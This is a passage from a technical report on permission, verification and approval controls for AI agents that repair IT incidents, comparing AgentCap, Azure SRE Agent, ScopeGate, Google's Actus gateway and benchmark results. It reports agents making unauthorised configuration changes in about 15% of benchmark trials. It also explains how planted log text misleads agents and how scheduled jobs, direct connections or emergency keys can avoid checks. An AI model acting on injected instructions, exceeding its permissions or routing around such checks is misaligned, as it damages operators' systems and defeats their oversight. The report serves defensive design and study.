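Suppose the agent on O has a token for three deletions in D's archive directory within 30 seconds, with a remaining depth of two. It can give a helper agent a token for one deletion within 20 seconds, with a depth of one. The helper can't extend the time or switch to the write-ahead log's directory. Each sender signs what it passes on, and the gateway follows the signatures back to the token the policy engine issued. It rejects the call if anyone has revoked any token in that chain.

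The action and resource must stay the same, so the agent on O can't narrow its permission from the whole directory to one file. To limit permission to that file, someone would have to define it as a separate resource in the policy. The token also has no field for a person, so AgentCap would need a separate check of the engineer's permissions to satisfy the intersection rule. AgentCap doesn't yet suit the earlier example in which another team runs the database agent, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently administered agents to future work.

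The evaluation of AgentCap used two benchmarks in which planted text is meant to redirect an agent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User's tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
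| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The rest got through gaps in the policy, such as an untrusted field that nobody had labelled. AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points.

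These results show that a well-written policy can stop many attacks, but they are weaker evidence about remediation. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, and the attacks came from existing benchmarks, so nobody had designed them to get past AgentCap. For InjecAgent, the policy also used a list of which tool each task legitimately needs. An operations team has no such list for a fault it hasn't seen, so its policy would have to allow a wider range of fixes, and an attacker could recommend a harmful one that the policy allows.

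The evidence on delegation comes from small controlled tests, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Verifying a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify skipping the check.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. At the default settings, three suspicious events in a row, such as refused requests, take an agent out of service. This would contain an agent that keeps probing for gaps. But an attacker who could get the agent on O to make three forbidden requests in a row could disable it during an incident.

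### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has its own identity and can also act with an administrator's credentials. According to Microsoft, creating an agent produces two managed identities, one for internal use and one to which customers assign permissions. Some connections rely on a person, such as the one to GitHub, which uses an employee's sign-in.

At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft added an Entra identity for the agent and previewed connections to AWS and Google Cloud. The agent presents its Azure identity to get temporary access to an AWS role, so the customer doesn't have to store AWS keys. The agent appears in AWS's log under the same session name in every investigation, so an investigator would have to compare times or check the agent's own records to find out which incident led to a particular call.

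The agent has two permission levels, Reader, which is read-only, and Privileged. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, even a Reader agent receives a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which may include far more resources than the customer chose for the agent. An attacker who misled a Reader agent might therefore get it to close the alert about the attack.

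Permissions for people are separate. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles:

| Role | Request an action | Approve an action | Create scheduled tasks | Write response plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | No | No | No |
| Standard User | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Author | No | No | No | Yes |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These roles govern use of the agent, not of the resources it manages, so a subscription owner who has only the Author role on the agent can't approve its actions.

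The agent also has two main run modes. In Review mode, it proposes each change to Azure resources and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and the agent's general setting defaults to it. But response plans, which tell the agent how to handle incidents, and scheduled tasks have their own settings, which default to Autonomous and override the general one.

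Standard Users can create scheduled tasks and Authors can write response plans, but neither can approve an action. Unless the service makes a further check, a Standard User could schedule a Privileged agent to make a change that would need an administrator's approval in Review mode.

Some limits apply in either mode. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* says the agent never runs delete or remove commands, or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets. It also leaves alone any resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. Otherwise, the agent can run any Azure command-line command that its permissions allow. Blocking commands by name might miss a deletion inside a script that the agent sends to a virtual machine.

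### When the agent borrows an administrator's permissions

If the agent lacks permission for a command, it can ask to use an administrator's:

1. The agent runs the command with its managed identity, and Azure refuses.
2. The agent reports the error and the part of Azure's API it needs. The button reads "Grant permissions" instead of the usual "Approve action".
3. An administrator of the agent clicks the button. Standard Users can see the message but not use the button.
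4. The agent repeats the command with the administrator's credentials.
5. If the command succeeds, the result names the administrator. If the administrator's own permissions on the resource are too narrow, the command fails.

This happens in both run modes, so even an agent in Autonomous mode has to wait for a person at this point.

When Azure denies an agent's command, the fallback can run it with the administrator's permissions. This lets the agent exceed its own permissions, but not the administrator's. A strict intersection rule would allow only actions that both the agent and the administrator are permitted to take, so an agent with the Reader role could never restart W, no matter who approved it.

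Microsoft's Reader agent can fairly be described as having two limits, one for what it may do alone and a wider one for what it may do with an administrator's consent. This design is reasonable if somebody sets the wider limit deliberately, but here the only limits are the approving administrator's own permissions and the general blocks on deletion, Key Vault and locked resources. Those blocks do not cover the command that assigns roles, which *Execute Mitigations* gives as an example of what the agent can run. If an administrator with the right to assign roles approved such a command, the agent could turn a temporary grant into a permanent permission.

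How long the agent keeps the administrator's token determines whether the fallback stays within the task's limit. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* says the agent encrypts and stores the token and, in a "deep investigation", reuses it for every operation in that investigation, but not for other tasks or sessions. Another version of the same documentation says the agent does not retain the administrator's permissions and returns to its own identity after the operation. The two statements agree only if "operation" means the whole investigation. In that case, an administrator who agrees to one restart may also be supplying credentials for later commands. Those later changes should still need approval in Review mode, but neither description requires approval in Autonomous mode.

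The message also shows the administrator a scope such as Azure's management API, which covers far more than one host. A token limited to restarting W once in the next five minutes would follow the rule much more closely.

When the agent does have permission, the limits on the person's own permissions are not enforced. In an older example from Microsoft, a Standard User asks for a configuration fix, an administrator approves it, and the agent carries it out with its own permissions. The change succeeds because the agent is allowed to modify the resource, and the example includes no check that the administrator is also allowed to.

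Microsoft comes closer to the rule in an agent service that it previewed at Ignite. Developers can start a session with the agent from an application's page in the Azure portal. The agent works under the developer's own identity, sees only what the developer may see and asks before it reads anything. It can't change resources, so the developer has to apply any fix.

### Across customers' tenants

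Whose permissions apply matters more when a service company runs the agent for its customers. Each customer has its own tenant, a separate directory of users and resources in Microsoft's cloud, and can delegate access to the company through a service called Azure Lighthouse. *Managing Multi‑Tenant Azure Resource with SRE Agent and Lighthouse* (Mandal, 2026) gives a sample set-up in which the agent receives three read-only roles in the customer's subscription. The service company's engineer receives the Contributor role, which allows changes to most resources, and may also assign that role to managed identities there.

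Mandal doesn't discuss the fallback. If it works across tenants as it does within one, the agent could use the engineer's permissions to change a customer's resources whenever an administrator at the service company allowed it. The customer would have accepted the delegation once, in advance, and could not approve or refuse individual commands.

The engineer may have the same role in many tenants. If the role covered 30 customers and the token were valid for Azure's whole management API, an agent responding to an incident at one customer would hold a credential for all 30. The Kaseya attackers exploited this kind of reach. A task limit that named the affected customer's subscription would restrict the credential to that customer.

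### Standards at the end of 2026

The basic parts of delegation are adopted standards. The IETF has standardised OAuth 2.0, its token format and token exchange. SPIFFE has published specifications and working software, but an open-source community maintains it, not the IETF. All of these predate today's AI agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to tools, relies on OAuth for authorisation. In February 2026 NIST noted that MCP follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft. MCP's rules cover access to a tool server. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that these rules don't standardise checks on the purpose of each call or on where its arguments came from.

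Other IETF documents are proposals called Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. In 2025 the IETF's OAuth working group was developing two that are relevant to remediation. "Transaction tokens" would carry the original requester's identity through a series of services in one organisation, and "identity chaining" would let software use a token from one organisation to obtain a token in another. Another proposal, which the group had not adopted, would have users consent to a named AI agent when they grant access. Operators who build on such drafts may have to change their systems when the text changes.

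NIST's work is also at an early stage. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to handle delegation and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions, but doesn't answer either question. Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In the abstract of his November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) describes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorised. As of mid-November, NIST had yet to publish a draft description of it.

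NIST has separately collected comments on the security of AI agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that commenters broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents. Companies such as Okta and Cloudflare asked for unique agent identities, narrowly scoped permissions and revocation at machine speed.

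The identity project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. It will start with agents that organisations run on their own systems and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It may therefore offer little help to a database team deciding whether to accept a request from another company's agent.

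## How can each remediation be checked before it runs?

Per-action authorisation checks each action an agent requests before it runs. An administrator who gives the agent on O a deletion tool has allowed it to delete files in general, but hasn't decided whether it may delete three particular files on D at this moment. The check runs outside the language model and allows or refuses the action based on the exact values the model has filled in, such as the host and the paths. AgentCap does this by issuing a token for each call, but such checks are still unusual. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) compares today's agents to early web services, which had no standard way to delegate access until OAuth.

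### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's requests to tools. In 2026 Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three frameworks to find out whether anything checks the values a model supplies before a tool runs. The three were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe.

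All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values the model supplies are permitted. LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and runs it with those values without checking them. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't treat it as a possible attack. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, which Stripe's keys can narrow further, but it passes on the amount and customer the model chose without checking them. Stripe may make further checks on its own servers, but Mellafe Zuvic did not examine those. He presents these behaviours as defaults that developers need to add to, and doesn't claim to have found a security flaw in any of the products.

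The gap matters because some models often make bad requests when misled. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. A company that handles thousands of alerts a day has a reason to choose a cheaper model. Results also varied between individual models: GPT-4o mini attempted the action in every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the test texts himself, so other wording might produce different rates.

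### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. It applies these rules in order:

1. **Scope.** Refuse any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. **Authorisation.** Refuse if a restricted value, such as a payout account, isn't on the list of permitted values.
3. **Money ceiling.** Refuse unless the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.
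4. **Idempotency.** Refuse an action with side effects if trusted software hasn't attached a unique key to it. The key lets the tool recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate checks only that the key is there.
5. **Default deny.** Allow the call only if it passes every rule, and refuse it if an error occurs.

Administrators write the policy, and the model must have no influence on it, even indirectly. For example, if a team had a language model draft the list of safe directories from D's documentation, text planted there could add a directory to the list.

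ScopeGate blocked the payout to an attacker's account that LangChain had carried out under its default settings. It also blocked all 48 forbidden calls that Mellafe Zuvic had written to get past it, using tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters. These calls had exposed a mistake in an earlier version. Programs can represent an invalid number as NaN, "not a number", and any comparison with NaN is false. The earlier version apparently tested whether the amount was above the ceiling, so it let a payment of NaN through.

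In a further test, another language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. It made 29 forbidden requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. (Nine other requests were malformed and two were legitimate.)

The results are encouraging for payments, where a policy can list every permitted account. However, Mellafe Zuvic designed both the check and its tests, and 40 rounds is a short attack. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main comparison, but a check that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

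Some relevant facts don't fit in a list of permitted values, such as whether a path came from the engineer or from a log. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to sort such facts into fixed categories, and fixed rules then determine whether the action may run. Planted text might still lead the model to choose the wrong category, but it can't change the rules.

### The same check for deleting files on D

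For the clean-up on D, ScopeGate's rules might become the following:

```
decide(request):
    if the tool is not "delete_files":            refuse
    if the host is not D:                         refuse
    for each path in the request:
        find the file the path really leads to
        if it is not inside /srv/archive:         refuse
    measure the total size of the files on D
    if the size is not between 0 and 20 GB:       refuse
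    if the incident is not open, or not about D:  refuse
    if the request ID is missing or already used: refuse
    otherwise:                                    allow
    on any error:                                 refuse
```

The size rule replaces ScopeGate's money ceiling. ScopeGate can read the amount from a payment request, because that is what the tool will pay. An agent's statement of how much it will delete could be wrong, so this check has to measure the files itself. It also has to get the incident's status from the incident system. If the agent could open incidents, it could supply its own justification.

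Suppose the agent makes two requests during the same incident:

| Rule | Request to delete three old logs | Request to delete the write-ahead log |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | delete_files: passes | delete_files: passes |
| Host | D: passes | D: passes |
| Path | Three files in /srv/archive: passes | /srv/archive/../../var/lib/postgresql/16/main/pg_wal: refused |
| Size | 12 GB: passes | Not checked |
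| Incident | Open, about D's disk: passes | Not checked |
| Request ID | New: passes | Not checked |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The refused path begins with the archive directory, but each ".." moves up one level, so the full path leads to PostgreSQL's write-ahead log. A check that compared only the start of the path would have allowed the deletion.

### A closed list of actions

A check is easier to write if the agent can ask for only a few things. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe such a system for security teams, who respond to break-ins. (SIEM and XDR are types of software that collect security alerts and respond to them.)

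The language model in this system never writes a command. It chooses one of six intents: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from the system's own templates. It also names the target. A central server then does the following:

1. It confirms that the intent is on the list.
2. It checks the form of the target, for example that an address to block is a valid IP address.
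3. It inserts the target into a fixed command for the host's operating system.
4. It confirms that the command uses a permitted program and contains no characters that could make the host run something else.
5. It sends the command to a small program on the host, which runs it.

An attacker who misleads the model can influence which intent and target it chooses, but can't add a command. On D, one intent might be to delete archived logs older than a given number of days. The agent would choose only that number, which must be at least thirty. These intents are similar to a set of runbooks, except that a model decides which one to use.

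Koutidis and colleagues simulated three kinds of break-in, and the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the address behind a password-guessing attack. In one, it correctly chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the server's format check would have rejected that target. In the other four, the attacker was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking the attacker's address when it should have proposed disabling the account. No command ran, because the researchers had set the system to wait for manual approval.

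They count the last four as contained, since blocking an address is a permitted action. That is generous, because the commands were valid but would have left the account open to the attacker. A valid address can also be the wrong one to block. If all of W's visitors arrived through one load balancer, blocking its address would take the website down.

The system also has a filter, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, that uses a language model to check text for an attacker's instructions before the main model reads it. The filter raised detection of injected text from 25.0% to 94.5% of 200 examples and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The closed list did not contribute to this improvement.

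The filter may do worse at protecting a remediation agent, because all 200 examples came from public collections of prompts that ask a model for harmful behaviour. The researchers wrapped these prompts in log formats and sometimes disguised them. The planted text in Pasquini and colleagues' attack instead read like ordinary troubleshooting advice, and other filters missed most or all of it. The NeMo filter is also slow, with a median of 14.14 seconds per request compared with 0.31 seconds without it. When a small model screened the requests first, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

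Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their short list of actions is better suited to containing a break-in than to repairing a fault. Patching a program or restoring an earlier configuration would require a longer list or a person's approval, and a longer list gives a misled model more actions to choose from.

### Separating reading from writing

Most of an agent's work during an incident is reading, and it needs no power to change anything while it reads. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, build this into an operations agent by dividing it into four parts:

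| Part | Job | What it may do on a host |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans the investigation and chooses the next step | Nothing |
| Probe | Collects logs, settings and status | Run read-only commands |
| Compressor | Shortens the Probe's and Executor's output for the Observer | Nothing |
| Executor | Applies fixes | Run commands that match 47 permitted patterns |

The Executor can also have the Probe take one more look at the system before it acts.

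Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, the benchmark whose applications Pasquini and colleagues attacked. With GPT-4o mini as the model, AOI solved 58.1% of them. STRATUS, an earlier system, solved 43.0%, and the benchmark's own simple agent solved 14.7%. Of the thirteen tasks that required a fix, AOI solved seven, STRATUS three and the simple agent one.

Yang and colleagues credit the separation, which they say lets the agent explore freely and discourages it from attempting a fix too early. This is plausible, but AOI also stores and summarises evidence differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the separation. The choice of model also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the simple agent without separation, solved 10 of the 13 repair tasks.

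These tasks measure whether an agent solves the problem, and they include no attacker. If the Probe's commands really are read-only, planted text couldn't make it change a host. But the text could pass through the Compressor to the Observer, which might then give the Executor a harmful instruction. If that instruction matched one of the 47 patterns, the Executor could carry it out.

### Google's gateway

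Google combines several of these ideas in one gateway for changes to its production systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it the Actuation Agent, or Actus. AI Operator has to go through Actus, which handles a request roughly as follows:

1. **Tool registry.** Actus offers AI Operator a list of tools, filtered to those currently available to it.
2. **Planning.** AI Operator submits a request called EvaluateAction. Actus fills in the necessary details and turns the request into a concrete plan.
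3. **Dry run.** Actus rehearses the plan to predict its outcome and how many systems it would affect, without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support this.
4. **Open incident.** Actus confirms that the action addresses an incident that is still open.
5. **Concurrent actions.** Actus checks for other actions under way at the same time.
6. **Risk.** If the risk score is too high or production is behaving unusually, Actus holds the action and asks an engineer to approve it. In Google's scale of autonomy levels, this moves the request down from level 3 to level 2.
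7. **Execution.** Actus runs the plan and keeps checking whether it has succeeded.

The risk depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Google's assessment includes deployments in progress, other incidents, the time of day and how many more errors the service can have before it misses its reliability target. Draining a site, which means sending its traffic elsewhere, may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. The gateway therefore checks that the remaining sites have enough capacity before a drain. It also limits the rate of such actions worldwide and applies the same rules to requests from people.

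Google's engineers can use an emergency stop, the "Red Button", to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' right to act without approval across all of Google's systems. Google also requires rate limits for each agent and automatic cut-offs, so that an agent stuck in a loop stops without anyone pressing the button. These controls don't reverse changes that have already finished.

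A gateway like this would have refused the PocketOS agent's deletion, provided the request had gone through it, because the agent was doing routine work with no incident open. The check for concurrent actions is meant for conflicts like the one between DynamoDB's two Enactors. But if the gateway ran that check only once, at the start, the result could go out of date, as it did for the slow Enactor.

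A dry run can also miss risks. For the clean-up on D, it would list the files and the space that deleting them would free, but it would not show that one of them is the only good backup unless somebody had recorded that where the software could find it.

Google's account is the strongest evidence that a company can run such a gateway in production. It is much weaker evidence of how well the checks work, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often Actus refuses requests, how often it refuses good ones, or how often it lets harmful ones through.

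### A signed certificate for each change

A request can change after somebody has approved it. *KedgeFlow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives permission to drain a test machine and uses that permission on a production database machine. If a connection fails just after the agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the command worked, and repeating it may do harm.

KedgeFlow addresses both with a signed permission that specifies one action, one target and one set of values, and can be used only once. A replacement permission shares that single use, so the agent can't use it to repeat a command that has already run.

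He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, also tie the permission to the evidence for the change. In their design the agent only proposes changes and holds no credentials for production. A separate program, the broker, carries the changes out. Their example is an agent that wants to open a port in a firewall during an outage:

1. Software turns the proposal into a contract with fixed fields: add a rule for port 443 to the firewall group sg-01, and delete the rule to reverse the change.
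2. Other software gathers the evidence, which includes measurements of the slow service, the current firewall settings and the incident ticket. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the evidence.
3. A scoring program rates the possible consequences at 8.5, which is high enough to require approval from both automatic reviewers and people.
4. The reviewers and the people sign the contract together with the digest, so nobody can reuse their approval for another change or with other evidence.
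5. A program called the airlock confirms that all the required signatures are present and issues a signed certificate with an expiry time.
6. Just before acting, the broker verifies the certificate. It also checks that nobody has revoked it, that the policy is still the same and that the firewall still matches the evidence.
7. The broker makes the change and records the result in a log that allows only additions.

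If the agent had proposed opening port 22, which SSH uses, to the whole internet, a reviewer responsible for security would have vetoed it.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum:

R = αB + βP + γS + δI + ηU

B stands for the number of systems affected, P for any extra privileges the change needs, S for the sensitivity of the data, I for how hard the change is to reverse, and U for uncertainty about the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with experts' judgements. Because the score is a sum, it can hide a single serious danger. For example, deleting the only good backup on D would affect one host and need no extra privileges, so its score could stay low unless irreversibility had a large weight. He and Yu partly deal with this by also prohibiting some actions outright, such as deleting audit logs.

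The broker's comparison with the live system guards against an outdated check like the one behind the DynamoDB outage. A short gap remains between the broker's last check and the change, which only the host can close, by checking and acting in one step. For instance, the clean-up service on D could lock each file, confirm that it hasn't changed since the approval and then delete it.

If a network failure prevents the broker from checking whether a certificate has been revoked, the broker refuses all high-risk changes. This is sensible if an attacker has cut the connection, but it also blocks legitimate repairs during an outage like GitHub's.

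He and Yu tested a prototype on a single workstation against simulated cloud services. Three engineers labelled 500 proposed changes with the correct decision, and the prototype processed each change five times. It chose the same kind of review as the engineers in 96.8% of cases and allowed an unsafe change in 0.4%, or ten of the 2,500 attempts if that rate covers them all. The rate in production could be higher or lower, depending on which changes the agents propose and how good the evidence is.

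Automatic checks are unlikely to delay remediation much. The simplest policy check took about 2 milliseconds, automatic review took a median of 185 milliseconds, and the broker's verification took 0.15 milliseconds. Waiting for human signatures would take far longer.

### Permitted actions for the wrong reason

All of these systems can let through a permitted action that the agent has chosen for a bad reason. Suppose a visitor plants text in W's logs that blames the errors on old archives, and D's only good backup is in the archive directory. The agent asks to delete the backup. The host and directory are correct, and the size is within the limit. An incident is also open, because the visitor's failing requests set off the alert, as in Pasquini and colleagues' attack. Checking for an open incident can stop an agent that strays from its task, but it does little against someone who can cause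 one.

He and Yu's digest doesn't help here either, because it proves that nobody altered the evidence after the software collected it, and W's log really did record the visitor's text. He and Yu list false evidence from an authorised source as a remaining risk. Their automatic reviewers might detect that the explanation makes no sense, but if those reviewers are language models, the same text could mislead them too.

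AIOpsShield addresses the problem earlier by removing visitors' text before the agent reads it. A team can also write rules about results, which apply whatever the agent's reasons. For example, D could refuse to delete a backup until it has confirmed that a newer one works. Such a rule would stop both the misled agent and one that had made a mistake, but the team has to foresee each loss and write a rule for it.

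### Routes that avoid the check

A check also does nothing about actions that never reach it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent can act, including tool requests, direct network connections and jobs that run later. They then work out which paths a check covers from each of several positions:

| Position of the check | Paths covered, out of 15 | What the check can see |
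|---|---|---|
| Gateway to tool servers reached over the web | 1 | The content of each tool request |
| Gateway to all tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3, and blocks 1 more | The content of each tool request |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 | The tool, its values and the session |
| Kernel of the operating system | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

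The table leaves out some paths that depend on how a company sets up its systems. The kernel covers so many paths because programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. However, its records don't show which tool request led to a given file access, and they include the activity of unrelated programs.

Five paths bypass checks placed anywhere except in the kernel, at least in principle. They include file changes that a tool's code makes directly, background programs that keep running after a tool call ends, and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. Using both a gateway and a check inside the agent's software doesn't cover any of them.

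To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 actions through real products and recorded what happened with a separate sensor in the kernel. A check inside the agent's software, combined with a gateway, covered all seven tool requests. It missed the other eight actions, which made direct network connections, launched programs, wrote files and read credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, covered seven of those eight but missed one network message and all seven tool requests. Together the two set-ups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers ran them separately.

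This is good evidence that the position of a check matters, and that a product may cover less than its position allows. However, the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures in the table rest mostly on analysis. The study also measures only whether an action is visible to a check, and a badly written policy could still allow a harmful action that is visible.

A gateway in front of the PocketOS agent's tools would not have intercepted its direct call to Railway's API unless PocketOS had also blocked direct connections. On the example hosts, an agent that can run shell commands on O could schedule a job there that logs in to D an hour later, and a check on the agent's tool requests wouldn't detect that login.

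The operations team can block most such routes by giving D's credential only to the gateway or broker and setting D to accept changes from nothing else. The agent's scheduled job would then have no key to D. He and Yu's guarantee depends on this arrangement. But it makes the gateway a controller, so an intruder who takes it over can skip its checks on every host it manages. The team will probably also want an emergency login to D in case the gateway fails. If the agent can read the key for that login, it can make changes to D that the gateway would have refused.

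## When should a person approve a remediation?

Automatic checks can only apply rules that somebody wrote beforehand. An on-call engineer who knows that D's archive directory holds the only good backup could stop its deletion even if no rule forbids it. But W keeps returning errors while the agent waits for her answer. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much damage its errors do and how carefully she reads the request.

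### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five autonomy levels by who carries out each step of a remediation:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Execute | Direct several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| 2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
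| 3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| 4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At level 2, the agent prepares a change and makes it once an engineer approves. At level 3, it acts alone, but only in well-defined cases. At level 4, it also handles incidents that need several steps, where it has to change its plan if the first fix fails. One agent can work at two levels. For example, AI Operator is at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

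The levels describe who acts but not what the agent can do. Bilal and colleagues define level k as a set of three things:

A(k) = (tools for reading, tools for writing, checks the agent can't bypass)

Under this definition, an agent that may restart W unattended is at a different level from one that may delete D's database unattended, although neither needs approval.

Google's agents that make changes start at level 2 and move up only for bounded cases in which they have shown sustained success. To measure success, Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents and compares their answers with fixes that human experts have verified. An agent that recommends a rollback, for example, gets no credit unless it names the right program and version.

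This is a sensible rule, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the success rate or the number of incidents an agent needs for promotion. The number matters a lot, because handling n similar incidents without an error only establishes, with 95% confidence, that an agent's true error rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs are compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and many kinds of incident never happen that often.

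Google reports cuts of 10% and roughly 44% in time to mitigation, but both come from level 1, where software only helps people diagnose a fault, so neither is evidence that agents save time or are safe when they act alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one run in which AI Operator misdiagnosed a fault and failed to fix it, but they give no error rate for the actions it takes without approval.

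### How often agents repair faults correctly

Without such a figure from Google, the best public evidence comes from benchmarks, on which agents have improved quickly. Agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios in *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), a set of IT tasks developed at IBM. In a newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), agents only diagnose incidents, working from saved records. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark launched in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page.

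An agent scores zero on an attempt if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the proportion of its named causes that are correct. An agent that names the true cause and one component that was not at fault gets 50%, so these percentages are not shares of incidents solved.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested repairs as well as diagnoses, using 90 faults in live test systems. They ran each fault with and without "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. These were the results in May 2026:

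| Agent and model | Repaired, without and with noise | Diagnosed and repaired, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

SREGym includes 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and the original ITBench. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% of these without noise, but only 59.0% of 13 problems of types missing from the older benchmarks, such as disk errors and overloads that persist after their trigger has gone. High scores on the older problems are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will repair unfamiliar faults. The older problems can also be too easy. Clark and colleagues note that a script that only restarts programs repeatedly passes 8 of ITBench's 18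 repair problems.

An approver should examine the diagnosis and the fix separately, because judging only the diagnosis would lead them to approve some bad fixes and refuse some good ones. When an agent in SREGym diagnosed the fault correctly, its repair still failed 11% to 32% of the time, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked 22% to 62% of the time, often because the agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy.

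*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models and uses a stricter test. A repair passes only if the service recovers while traffic continues, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope. In 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3%. Averaged over all its reasoning settings, Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. With only 20 tasks, that five-point gap could be due to chance.

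In 448 trials (about 15%), the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. Most of those changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. A fixed list of permitted settings would have automatically blocked all the unauthorised changes, so they support using automatic checks more than requiring human approval.

Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%. The administrators did the repairs themselves, though, and people who only approve an agent's proposals may not do as well.

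None of these benchmarks gives the figure an operator most needs, the chance that an unapproved action does harm. Many failed repairs leave the fault as it was and cost only time. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer with a measure called intervention risk:

risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

If an agent executed 40 actions, two of them outside the scope of the incident, and attempted one more that was forbidden, its risk would be 3/41, or about 7%. An operations team could calculate this from its own records. But the measure gives a needless restart of W the same weight as the deletion of D's database, so the team has to estimate the damage separately.

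### Weighing delay against damage

A simple rule combines these quantities. An agent should act without approval if

Δp × D < c × t

where Δp is the extra chance of a harmful error when nobody reviews the action, D is the average damage from such an error, c is the cost of each minute of waiting and t is the wait in minutes.

All the figures in this example are illustrative. If W's errors cost $200 a minute and an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, waiting costs $3,000. Assume that acting without approval leads to five extra harmful errors per hundred actions:

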